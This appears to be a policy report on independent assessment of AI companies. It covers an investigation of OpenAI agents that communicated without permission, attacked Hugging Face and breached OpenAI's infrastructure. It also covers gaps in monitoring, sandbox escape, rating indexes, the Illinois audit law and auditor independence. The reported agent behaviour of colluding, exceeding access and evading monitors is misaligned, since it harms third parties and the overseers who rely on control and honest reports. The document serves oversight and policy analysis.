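OpenAI limited the inquiry to June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records came from the last week of that period. It also excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes. The investigators could therefore explain how some 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and how about 700 of them had joined the attack, but not whether OpenAI had responded well. Charnock and colleagues add that they could not question the main model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

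The investigators also had far more material than they could read, with about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. Many were millions of *tokens* (words or parts of words) long. A record of three million tokens, or roughly two million words, would take one person more than two weeks to read at eight hours a day. So the investigators gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages.

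One of these agents missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and they often accepted the reasoning of the agents they were studying. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies but could not rule them out. A model from another company would have been a safer choice, if OpenAI had been willing to let it read the records. Even so, the investigators say they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

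### Access equal to an employee's

Charnock and colleagues used both assessments to work out what future ones should include. They concentrate on the risks of AI that companies use internally, and recommend that assessors examine at least three areas:

| Area | What assessors would try to find out | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of internal agents | How much activity monitors cover, how often they miss harmful actions, and whether anyone reviews alarms in time | Coverage figures, live tests, incident logs |
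| Security controls and permissions | Whether agents can escape the environments that confine them, or obtain access they do not need | Tests of those environments, access records |
| Model alignment | Whether harmful tendencies appear during training or use, and whether current methods will work on stronger models | Versions saved during training, records of use, interviews with researchers |

Company statistics on monitoring are not enough, because an assessor has to know which actions the monitors miss as well as how many. OpenAI had reported that its monitors missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic, but those monitors did not cover the cybersecurity tests in which the attack on Hugging Face began. In 10 million agent actions, 0.1% is 10,000. Missing them hardly matters if they are routine, but it may be the company's most dangerous gap if they come from agents practising cyberattacks.

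To assess alignment, assessors need to see a model before its training is finished. During the training of OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model wrote that it might be being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. A harmful tendency can also grow during training, and the model can then stop writing it down, so someone who tests only the finished model could miss it. Charnock and colleagues would also ask the company's researchers whether they expect their current methods to work in three, six and twelve months.

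They want assessors to combine direct access to systems, conversations with staff, and internal documents. Suppose a company's policy says that staff must review every serious alarm within an hour. The logs show that staff reviewed 150 of 200 alarms in time one month. In interviews, engineers explain that nobody is on duty at weekends, when most of the other 50 arrived. An assessor who read only the policy might think the safeguard was sound. With the logs and interviews, the assessor can see that it failed for a quarter of the alarms and that weekend staffing would probably fix most of those failures.

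Their central recommendation is equal access. Assessors should be able to see what the company's own risk assessors see, or what its senior alignment researchers see where the work calls for it. If they ask for anything else relevant, the company should provide it or give them a specific reason for refusing. Today, assessors mostly have to negotiate for whatever they get. The arrangements OpenAI announced in November would fall short of this standard if, as Sydney Von Arx said, none of the assessors can read internal messages.

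Assessors who have the same access as a company's staff also inherit the staff's blind spots. Fortune reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face. An embedded assessor with the same dashboards as OpenAI's staff might have missed the attack too, but would have been freer than the staff to ask beforehand why nobody was monitoring the tests of those agents.

### Four levels of assurance

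Assessments differ so much in depth that readers need to know how far to trust each one. In January 2026, before METR's work inside the four companies, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, an auditor relies heavily on what the company says and mostly judges a particular system. At higher levels, the auditor assumes less and examines more of the company.

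AAL-1 corresponds to the best practice at the time, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. They recommend AAL-2, which requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of risk across the company, as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived the auditor about anything important.

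The Frontier Risk Report seems to fall between the first two levels. METR looked at whole companies and saw a good deal of private information, as AAL-2 requires, but much of it came from the companies' own answers. The investigation at OpenAI fell far short of AAL-4. According to METR, OpenAI attested that its records were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign to the contrary. An AAL-4 auditor would need a way to confirm this without relying on OpenAI's word.

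A forum could print an assurance level (AAL) beside each finding about a company, so that a claim based on a questionnaire would not look as solid as one an assessor had tested. The level measures how thoroughly the auditor looked, not how safe the company is. A company that allows an AAL-2 audit may well look worse than a competitor that allows only AAL-1, because the auditor found more problems.

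### The companies' case for narrower access

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, sets out a more cautious approach in a paper on third-party assessment. The paper deals mainly with tests of models and leaves out wider audits, so it does not directly address the proposals for embedded assessors, but its principles would still restrict such assessors considerably.

The paper says assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary", and companies should protect training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Assessors should also prove that they can keep information secret before they receive any. Theft of the weights is a serious concern because a thief could run a dangerous model without its safeguards.

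The industry body also wants assessors' access to depend on the purpose of the assessment. An assessor who repeats a company's test needs the model and the test's documentation, while one who designs new tests needs more time with the model. For a model far from any dangerous threshold, a limited check of the company's own work may be enough. Outside assessment can complement internal safety work but cannot replace it, because a company's own teams know its systems best. Qualified assessors are scarce, and their results are hard to compare without technical standards.

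In response to concerns about secrecy, Charnock and colleagues argue that assessors working on a company's premises can be safer than remote ones, because they can use the company's computers and leave without copies, whereas remote access exposes passwords and data to the internet. Other industries already do this. In American patent cases, for example, experts read a company's source code on guarded computers and cannot take copies away. Charnock and colleagues add that an assessor bound by strict rules on later employment might carry fewer secrets to a competitor than an employee who is free to join one.

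Limiting access to the minimum necessary is harder to defend as a general rule, because someone has to decide what is necessary before the investigation has shown what matters. At OpenAI, the investigators needed three visits and a second set of records to get their account right, and they say the broader data greatly strengthened it. The industry body also concedes in its own paper that a safeguard's documentation describes the intended design, which limits what reviewers can learn about how the safeguard performs in practice. Rein, for example, learned things during three weeks at Anthropic that reading alone would not have revealed.

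Its point about scarce assessors is stronger. Even if a company opens every system, three people with six days will still have to choose what to look at. Equal access would help most if assessors also had more staff and longer visits, which is partly why Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence.

AI companies that invite assessors in also face a legal risk, because they could create evidence for people who later sue them. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a report that its security consultant had written. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance how to handle such demands, but they accept that much of the risk is unavoidable, because the purpose of an assessment is to find problems. As long as the visits are voluntary, only the companies that agree to them take this risk.

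## Rating companies from public documents

Assessors can rate a company from its public documents without its permission. Two non-profits, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, rate AI companies mainly from their policies, test reports and other public material. They decide what a careful company would do or promise, score each company on each point, and publish their reasons so that others can check them. SaferAI examines one type of document closely, while the Future of Life Institute covers much more of each company's behaviour in less detail.

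### How SaferAI scores a safety framework

A *safety framework* is a company's published policy for finding, measuring and reducing catastrophic risks from its models. Twelve companies have published one since promising to do so at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025; revised March 2026), a SaferAI study, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. It adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so full marks represent what those industries would expect rather than current practice at any AI company.

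The criteria belong to four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

| Dimension | What the raters look for | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Whether the company covers known risks, searches for unknown ones and works out how they could cause harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk it will accept, and how it will know when it is near that limit | 17% | 28% |
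| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards and continued monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who can object and who audits | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | | 18% | 51% |

A company can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. Zero means the framework never mentions the subject, and 50% means a structured approach with important gaps. Saying that the company "may" do something scores lower than saying that it will. One researcher scored the first three dimensions, a second scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. For each of the 780 scores, they published the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

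One criterion is whether a company states, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each area. Meta scored 75% because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. xAI scored 50%. It names a limit for misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but none for loss of control. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase.

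Two further criteria with the same weight cover whether the company attaches probabilities and numbers to its limit. Meta scored 10% and 0% on these, so its average for the three was about 28%. That average makes up 80% of the score for setting a limit. The other 20% depends on how the company chose the limit. Meta scored zero on that part, which left it with about 22% for setting a limit. Setting a limit makes up 35% of risk analysis and evaluation, which is a quarter of the total. The first criterion therefore accounts for about 2.3% of a company's overall score (1/3 × 0.80 × 0.35 × 0.25).

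Meta gained about 1.75 percentage points from this criterion and Google DeepMind about 0.23. That difference is larger than the gap between their overall scores (21% and 20%), so a rater who found Google DeepMind's wording as clear as Meta's could have reversed their order. Small differences in rank therefore mean little, but the gap between Anthropic at the top (34%) and Cohere at the bottom (8%) is too large to come from any single judgement.

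None of the twelve companies reached 50% in any dimension. All of them scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, which is important to a forum that hopes to send in evaluators.

Stelling and colleagues combined the highest scores that any company had achieved on each criterion, using the usual weights. A company that adopted every best practice of its peers would score 51%, almost three times the median. Companies could improve most in governance, where they could copy board risk committees and internal auditors from banking. In risk analysis, even the combined best practices score only 28%, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out good methods.

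The 51% figure may somewhat overstate what leading developers would accept. Companies outside the top five developers set the best score on 24 of the 65 criteria, and an ambitious promise is easier to make if a company's models are far from dangerous. One of those companies is G42, which came third overall with 24% and had the best scores for its management risk committee and external audits. SaferAI helped write G42's framework and discloses this in a footnote, but it would have been better for someone else to score it.

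### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators include whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, how it protects whistleblowers and how it handles military uses of its AI. The latest edition, the fourth, came out in July. The institute's staff collected evidence until June 3 from public sources and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered.

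Seven reviewers, mostly professors, then graded the companies from A+ to F in the domains they knew best. They could decide which indicators in a domain mattered most. The institute converted the letters to numbers (a B is 3.0 and a C is 2.0), averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score.

| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score | SaferAI's score for its framework |
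|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | 34% |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | 20% |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | 21% |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | No framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | No framework |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | 16% |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No framework |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No framework |

The companies did worst in existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade in that domain, a D+, and six companies failed it.

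OpenAI's fall from C+ to C since the previous edition is one of the harder changes to interpret, because its score was only 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If five reviewers graded a domain and one of them had given OpenAI a B- (2.7) instead of a C, the domain average would have risen by 0.14 and the overall score by about 0.023, which is enough for a C+.

xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh was larger. Reviewers cited reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexual images of children. However, the institute had also added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, and xAI had failed to return the survey for the first time since the first edition. Readers cannot tell how much of the drop came from xAI's conduct and how much from the new indicators or the missing answers.

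The reviewers' comments are sometimes more informative than the grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, but Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company justified its change by arguing that the danger depends on what all developers do and that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. One reviewer thought the retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

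### Promises and practice

A rating based on documents can be too high or too low. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model. Another company might have good safeguards that it never describes. Stelling and colleagues also point out that they score whether a company has a process and cannot tell whether the process is good. A company could earn a high score for a clear danger threshold that it has set far too high.

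They reply that companies ought to publish the practices on their list, so a document that describes few of them deserves a low score whatever the company does in private. This is a good defence of the scores as a measure of accountability, but they don't measure danger, and a forum that used them to estimate the chance of a catastrophe would be misusing them.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. It cannot grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose enough. It also accepts that its grades for current harms rely heavily on benchmarks and probably understate the damage, since harms such as the loss of independent thinking are hard to measure.

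A company can also earn a high average while facing very serious questions about its conduct. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, notes that the top-ranked company, Anthropic, was reportedly linked to an American strike that killed about 120 people at a girls' school in Iran. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the company's system. The reviewers criticised Anthropic's military work, but military use is only one of nine indicators in one of six domains, so even a severe judgement on it could have little effect on the overall grade.

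Ratings also go out of date when companies rewrite their policies. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which Anthropic replaced on February 24, 2026, before the revised study appeared. The scores are still useful as a baseline. SaferAI also compared other frameworks with their earlier versions and found that Google DeepMind had replaced the names of three oversight bodies with the phrase "appropriate governance function", and that xAI had changed "would" to "may" in several commitments. A forum could repeat this comparison every year with little effort.

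### Credit for disclosure

Both methods favour companies that publish a lot. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, drew on all of a company's public documents. It later rated only frameworks, partly because large companies publish more, which could give them an unfair advantage. That makes the comparison fairer but leaves out most of the evidence about what companies did.

The Future of Life Institute kept the wider scope, and two of its ten indicators for information sharing reward cooperation with its own projects. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other is whether it endorsed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. If reviewers weighted the ten indicators equally, these two would account for a thirtieth of the overall score. Survey answers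 at least give the public new facts, but a company could have excellent safeguards and still disagree with the statement.

Mistral, the French company in last place, told AFP that the index did not suit its way of developing AI. Its models are open, so users can download and modify them. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* quotes Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replying that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" without getting a survey response. This does not really answer the objection. The index grades companies on stopping users from removing safeguards, which is harder once users have the model. But Mistral could publish a whistleblowing policy even with open models, and it had promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also make open models and scored more than twice as high.

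The Chinese companies are also difficult to rate because they answer more to binding regulations and government standards than to voluntary pledges. The institute gives its reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules for each domain, so they are less likely to mistake a difference in legal systems for carelessness. They still have to guess how closely a company follows rules it says little about.

### Who does the grading

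Reviewers who read the same evidence can disagree about what it means. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found too little information to judge governance, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. Reviewers also set their own weights, which the institute defends as a use of their expertise but admits makes the grades less consistent. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether an average of C came from two Cs or from a B and a D. Publishing the spread of grades without names would show the disagreement and still protect the reviewers.

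The Future of Life Institute, which produces the index, also has strong opinions about AI regulation. It launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for regulation in February 2026, according to its *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*. Tegmark said the purpose of the first index was "not to shame anybody", as quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The institute now says in the summary of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that it wants to create "reputational pressure".

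Its main protection against bias is that outside volunteer experts assign all the grades. The institute says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. However, it also chose the indicators and decided that existential safety, its own main concern, should count as much as any other domain. Removing that domain would make the leading companies look better but leave the top four in the same order, so the institute's priorities affect how bad the industry looks more than which companies lead it.

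Agreement between the index and SaferAI is weaker evidence than it appears, because the index uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to grade safety frameworks. The two disagree over Google DeepMind and Meta because Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments, while the index also gives credit for safety research and testing, in which Google DeepMind is stronger.

### Bluntness and access

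SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute rate companies from public documents, so they can name the worst company without risking future access. But they see much less than METR, which needed the companies' cooperation and tried not to reveal whose monitoring was weakest.

In July 2026, the index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the same month. The reviewers had noticed a relevant weakness: OpenAI had disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. But public documents did not show what the agents were doing during such a period. To find out, METR and Redwood Research had to read OpenAI's private records on terms that OpenAI largely set.

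A forum could have one team that scores public documents and never asks for access, and another that visits companies. The second team could check whether staff follow the policies the first team scored. A company angry about a low score might still turn the second team away, so it would be safer to give the two jobs to separate organisations.

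## Laws and pledges that bring an outside assessor in

Anthropic and OpenAI invited the assessors who have worked inside them, and either company could have refused. From 2028, an Illinois law will require the largest developers to admit an outside auditor once a year. Elsewhere in the United States, companies admit outsiders mainly because they promised to, under pressure from the incidents of summer 2026.

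### The Illinois audit

The law is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the House passed the Senate's version 110 to 0 without amending it. DLA Piper (2026) and Wilson Sonsini (2026) say the governor signed it on July 6, 2026, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives July 7. More importantly, DLA Piper describes the law as requiring audits of AI models, but the text requires an audit of whether the company has complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and transparency reports.

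The Act requires a company to hire an independent auditor every year if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. This duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later. The duty to publish and follow a safety framework also starts in 2028, but most of the Act takes effect in 2027.

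The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by hiring specialists. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. The company may pay for the audit, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture's business ties with Anthropic would disqualify it from auditing Anthropic.

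Auditors can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. The company can require them to work on its premises, forbid copying and restrict their notes. Their report must explain any material departures from the Act's requirements, assess the company's internal controls in detail, and disclose the conflicts of interest of everyone who worked on it. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

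If the attorney general asks the company for the report, the company may still apply the redactions that the Act permits. The Act exempts unredacted reports that the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators apparently expected the state to have some, but no clause requires a company to provide one.

Large developers must also send the state's emergency management agency a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. From 2029, the agency will produce a yearly report with anonymised information about these incidents. A thematic forum could use that report if the agency publishes it.

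Only the attorney general can sue a company for breaking the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company with revenue of $500 million takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours, so the fine is a weak deterrent. Bad publicity may worry the company more. Skipping the audit and failing to follow the company's own framework are both violations, so an unfavourable audit could lead to a penalty if the attorney general can still tell from the redacted report what went wrong.

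### Passing the audit while the risk stays high

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Act as part of a shift from asking companies to document their risk management to asking them to show that it works as intended. This improves on self-reporting, but the Act only requires a company to explain how it sets its danger thresholds, and lets the company decide how high they should be.

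A company might commit in its framework to cut an AI agent off from the internet if the agent can take over a well-defended test network in nine out of ten attempts. If its latest agent succeeds in six out of ten, and the company records the results, gets a senior manager's approval for the release and publishes its transparency report on time, the auditor would find that the company has complied.

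Suppose the agent escapes and attacks three real networks, each as well defended as the test one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it takes over at least one is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. A risk assessor would ask how likely such an escape is and whether nine out of ten is a sensible threshold. The Illinois auditor doesn't have to answer either question, because the recommendations the Act calls for are about improving compliance. Conversely, a company with fairly harmless models could break the law by publishing a change to its framework a few weeks late.

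The Act's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out some serious dangers. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in property damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight or evades the control of its developer or user. An attack by a novice who uses a model to break into a hospital's network would probably fall outside the definition, because a person is directing it. A model's help to human attackers is clearly covered only when it concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A forum would therefore have to estimate the danger to hospitals separately.

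### California, New York and the European Union

Illinois legislators based much of their Act on two earlier laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but neither requires an audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls an audit requirement a significant step further. Under SB 53, a developer has to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it does not have to hire any. If its published account is wrong, officials have to find out by other means, such as from a whistleblower or after an accident.

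The European Union's Code of Practice instead uses outsiders to test models for systemic risks. Under Appendix 3.5 of its safety chapter, companies that sign must have qualified, independent external evaluators run these tests in addition to their own, with two exceptions. A company can skip the external tests for a particular risk if the model is at least as safe in that respect as one that has already been through the full process. It can also skip them if it looked for evaluators early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint any qualified ones. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

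A forum would want such tests as well as the Illinois audits. The second European exception could weaken the rule considerably, because qualified evaluators are scarce and some may refuse poor terms. Under the Code, companies are supposed to give evaluators adequate time and access, but a company that offered only four days, as OpenAI gave SecureBio, might find few willing evaluators and then claim the exception. Regulators would need to check what terms the company had offered.

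### The promises of September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of AI. In The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026), he commits Anthropic immediately to one step, giving outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" so that they can check whether the company follows its safety measures, report on incidents, and assess models during training. According to CzechCrunch's *Schopnosti AI začaly děsit i šéfy firem, které ji vyvíjí*, the evaluators would get desks, access cards, company laptops and the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and could publish findings without the company controlling the text.

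That day, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, saying that Amodei's direction was correct but the "details need working through", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

Leaders of six companies made a broader but weaker promise at the White House on September 29. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which sets out four layers of control. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes them:

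1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. The accord has no enforcement mechanism or deadlines. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it does not name a common auditor or a single testing method.

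A company could satisfy the third layer with a short visit by an auditor, whereas Amodei had promised permanent access. But the accord's fourth layer adds something useful, because managers will find it harder to hide a bad result if auditors report directly to independent board members.

### What the companies had done by December

Anthropic was the first to name an embedded evaluator, Accenture. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic was also discussing a role for METR, which would use its own money.

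OpenAI took longer and was still finalising contracts in October, when it dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whatever the reason, the dismissals could discourage staff from talking to assessors.

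On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and error) |
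| Transluce | What is missing from OpenAI's own tests of alignment after initial training |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

These are important subjects, and the assessors can see unreleased models and training data. But Apollo's team of six will stay for only four months. OpenAI said the programme supported its commitments under the White House accord. thezvi points out that it did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. He thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the accord but falls short of "employee-like access". That seems right, since the assessors, unlike employees, need OpenAI's approval before they talk to most of its staff.

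### Federal proposals

The most detailed proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on July 23. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), a new under secretary of commerce would license independent organisations to assess AI companies. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

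This goes further than the Illinois audit. According to Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this model of regulation, the bill would hold both companies and their assessors to one standard, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. Under that standard, an assessor could fail the imaginary company with the nine-out-of-ten threshold even though the company had followed its framework perfectly. Fathom wants the government to be able to act earlier, before a catastrophe is imminent.

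The bill could also end the Illinois audit before it begins. According to Trahan's office, it would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Illinois legislators had planned for a milder outcome, in which a company could follow a designated federal law instead of their Act if the federal requirements, including those for audits, were at least substantially equivalent.

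Progress has been slow. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November. Talks between the parties in the Senate had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate Senate bill from Mark Warner that would create a framework for testing models before release. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which leaked. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls it a variation on the FRONTIER Act and doubts that it is better than no law, because it would override so much state legislation.

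The Trump administration prefers voluntary review. In August it discussed a pre-release vetting framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that it had no plans to publish the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what a model must do to pass.

### Should audits be compulsory?

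A legal duty applies even to companies that would never agree to an outside assessment voluntarily. Under a voluntary system, a company with weak safeguards can refuse an assessor, or accept one and narrow the terms later, as OpenAI arguably did between September and November. Yearly audits of every large developer would also let a forum compare all of them, including those that would otherwise have declined. Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena's audience in September that large developers and safety advocates both favoured third-party auditing.

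AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion piece, argues that if Congress turned the accord into law, smaller competitors and makers of open models would have to pay for staff and committees that the six signatories already have. The Illinois revenue threshold partly answers this objection by exempting most start-ups, but it helps less for a company just above the threshold. If an audit cost $5 million, it would take 0.8% of the revenue of a company earning $600 million, but less than 0.01% for one earning $60 billion.

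The gap between test results and real-world risk may also be widening. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results become less reliable as assessors move from single models to groups of agents. A compulsory assessment based on poor tests could reassure the public without good reason.

This difficulty is more serious for the FRONTIER Act than for the Illinois law. An auditor can already establish whether a company ran the tests it promised and acted on the results, but the evidence needed to decide whether the company has adequately reduced the risk of catastrophe often does not exist yet. Fathom proposes keeping testing methods out of the statute, letting licensed assessors improve them, and revoking the licences of those whose work proves unreliable. But for the rarest disasters, regulators might learn that an assessor was unreliable only after one had happened.

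## Who pays, appoints and later employs the assessor

Under the Illinois Act, large developers choose and pay their own auditors. Even when the fee cannot depend on the result, an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to please the company. Accountants and pollution auditors have worked under similar arrangements for decades, and economists ran a large experiment in India to test what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor.

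### How honest assessors become lenient

Assessors can favour a company without lying, because much of their work involves judgement calls. Suppose a company's monitors catch 19 of 20 simulated attacks. An assessor could reasonably describe the miss as a minor gap or a serious one. An assessor who gives the company the benefit of the doubt in 30 of 40 such decisions will write a much more favourable report than one who does so in 10.

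Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that pressure on auditors usually builds up gradually, rather than arriving as a single choice between honesty and corruption. Auditors reason their way to the convenient answer while believing that they are impartial. The paper's term for this process is "moral seduction". If they are right, threatening to punish fraud will not help much, because people cannot avoid a bias they don't notice.

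*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an earlier experiment that supports this view. In it, 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous accounting cases. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were on average 30% more likely to approve its accounts than those who imagined working for someone else. The auditors had no real client to please, so the effect may be stronger when a contract is at stake.

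*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) warns that an assessor may come to rely on regular contracts from one AI company. An organisation with 20 staff that gets half its income from one developer could have to lay off ten people if it lost that contract. The person writing the report would know this even if the developer never mentioned it.

A company can also get a lenient report even if every auditor is unbiased. Suppose five auditors would score the same safeguard 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 out of 100. If the company can learn their views before hiring one, it can choose the auditor who would give 60, although the average is 50. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent companies from shopping around like this.

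Assessors can have a personal stake too. Many people with the right skills have worked at AI companies, and Koivula and Tlaie point out that they usually cannot sell their shares for some time after leaving. An assessor with $500,000 in such shares would lose $10,000 if a bad report lowered the price by 2%. Someone who hopes for a job at the company has a similar reason to be lenient, and friendship with its staff can also make an assessor lenient.

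The best-known failure is Arthur Andersen's auditing of the energy company Enron. In 2000, Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Koivula and Tlaie say that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client. Enron collapsed in 2001, and thousands of people lost their jobs and pensions. We cannot tell from one scandal how often such fees change an auditor's judgement, and nobody knows what Andersen would have reported without them.

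### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) provides the best evidence of cause and effect. The Indian state of Gujarat already required certain highly polluting plants to have a private audit every year. The plants chose and paid their auditors, who measured pollution and reported the results to the state regulator.

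The economists worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 plants. They randomly selected 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, plants no longer chose their auditors. Auditors were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

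Under the old system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot in the air), but independent measurements put the share at 59%.

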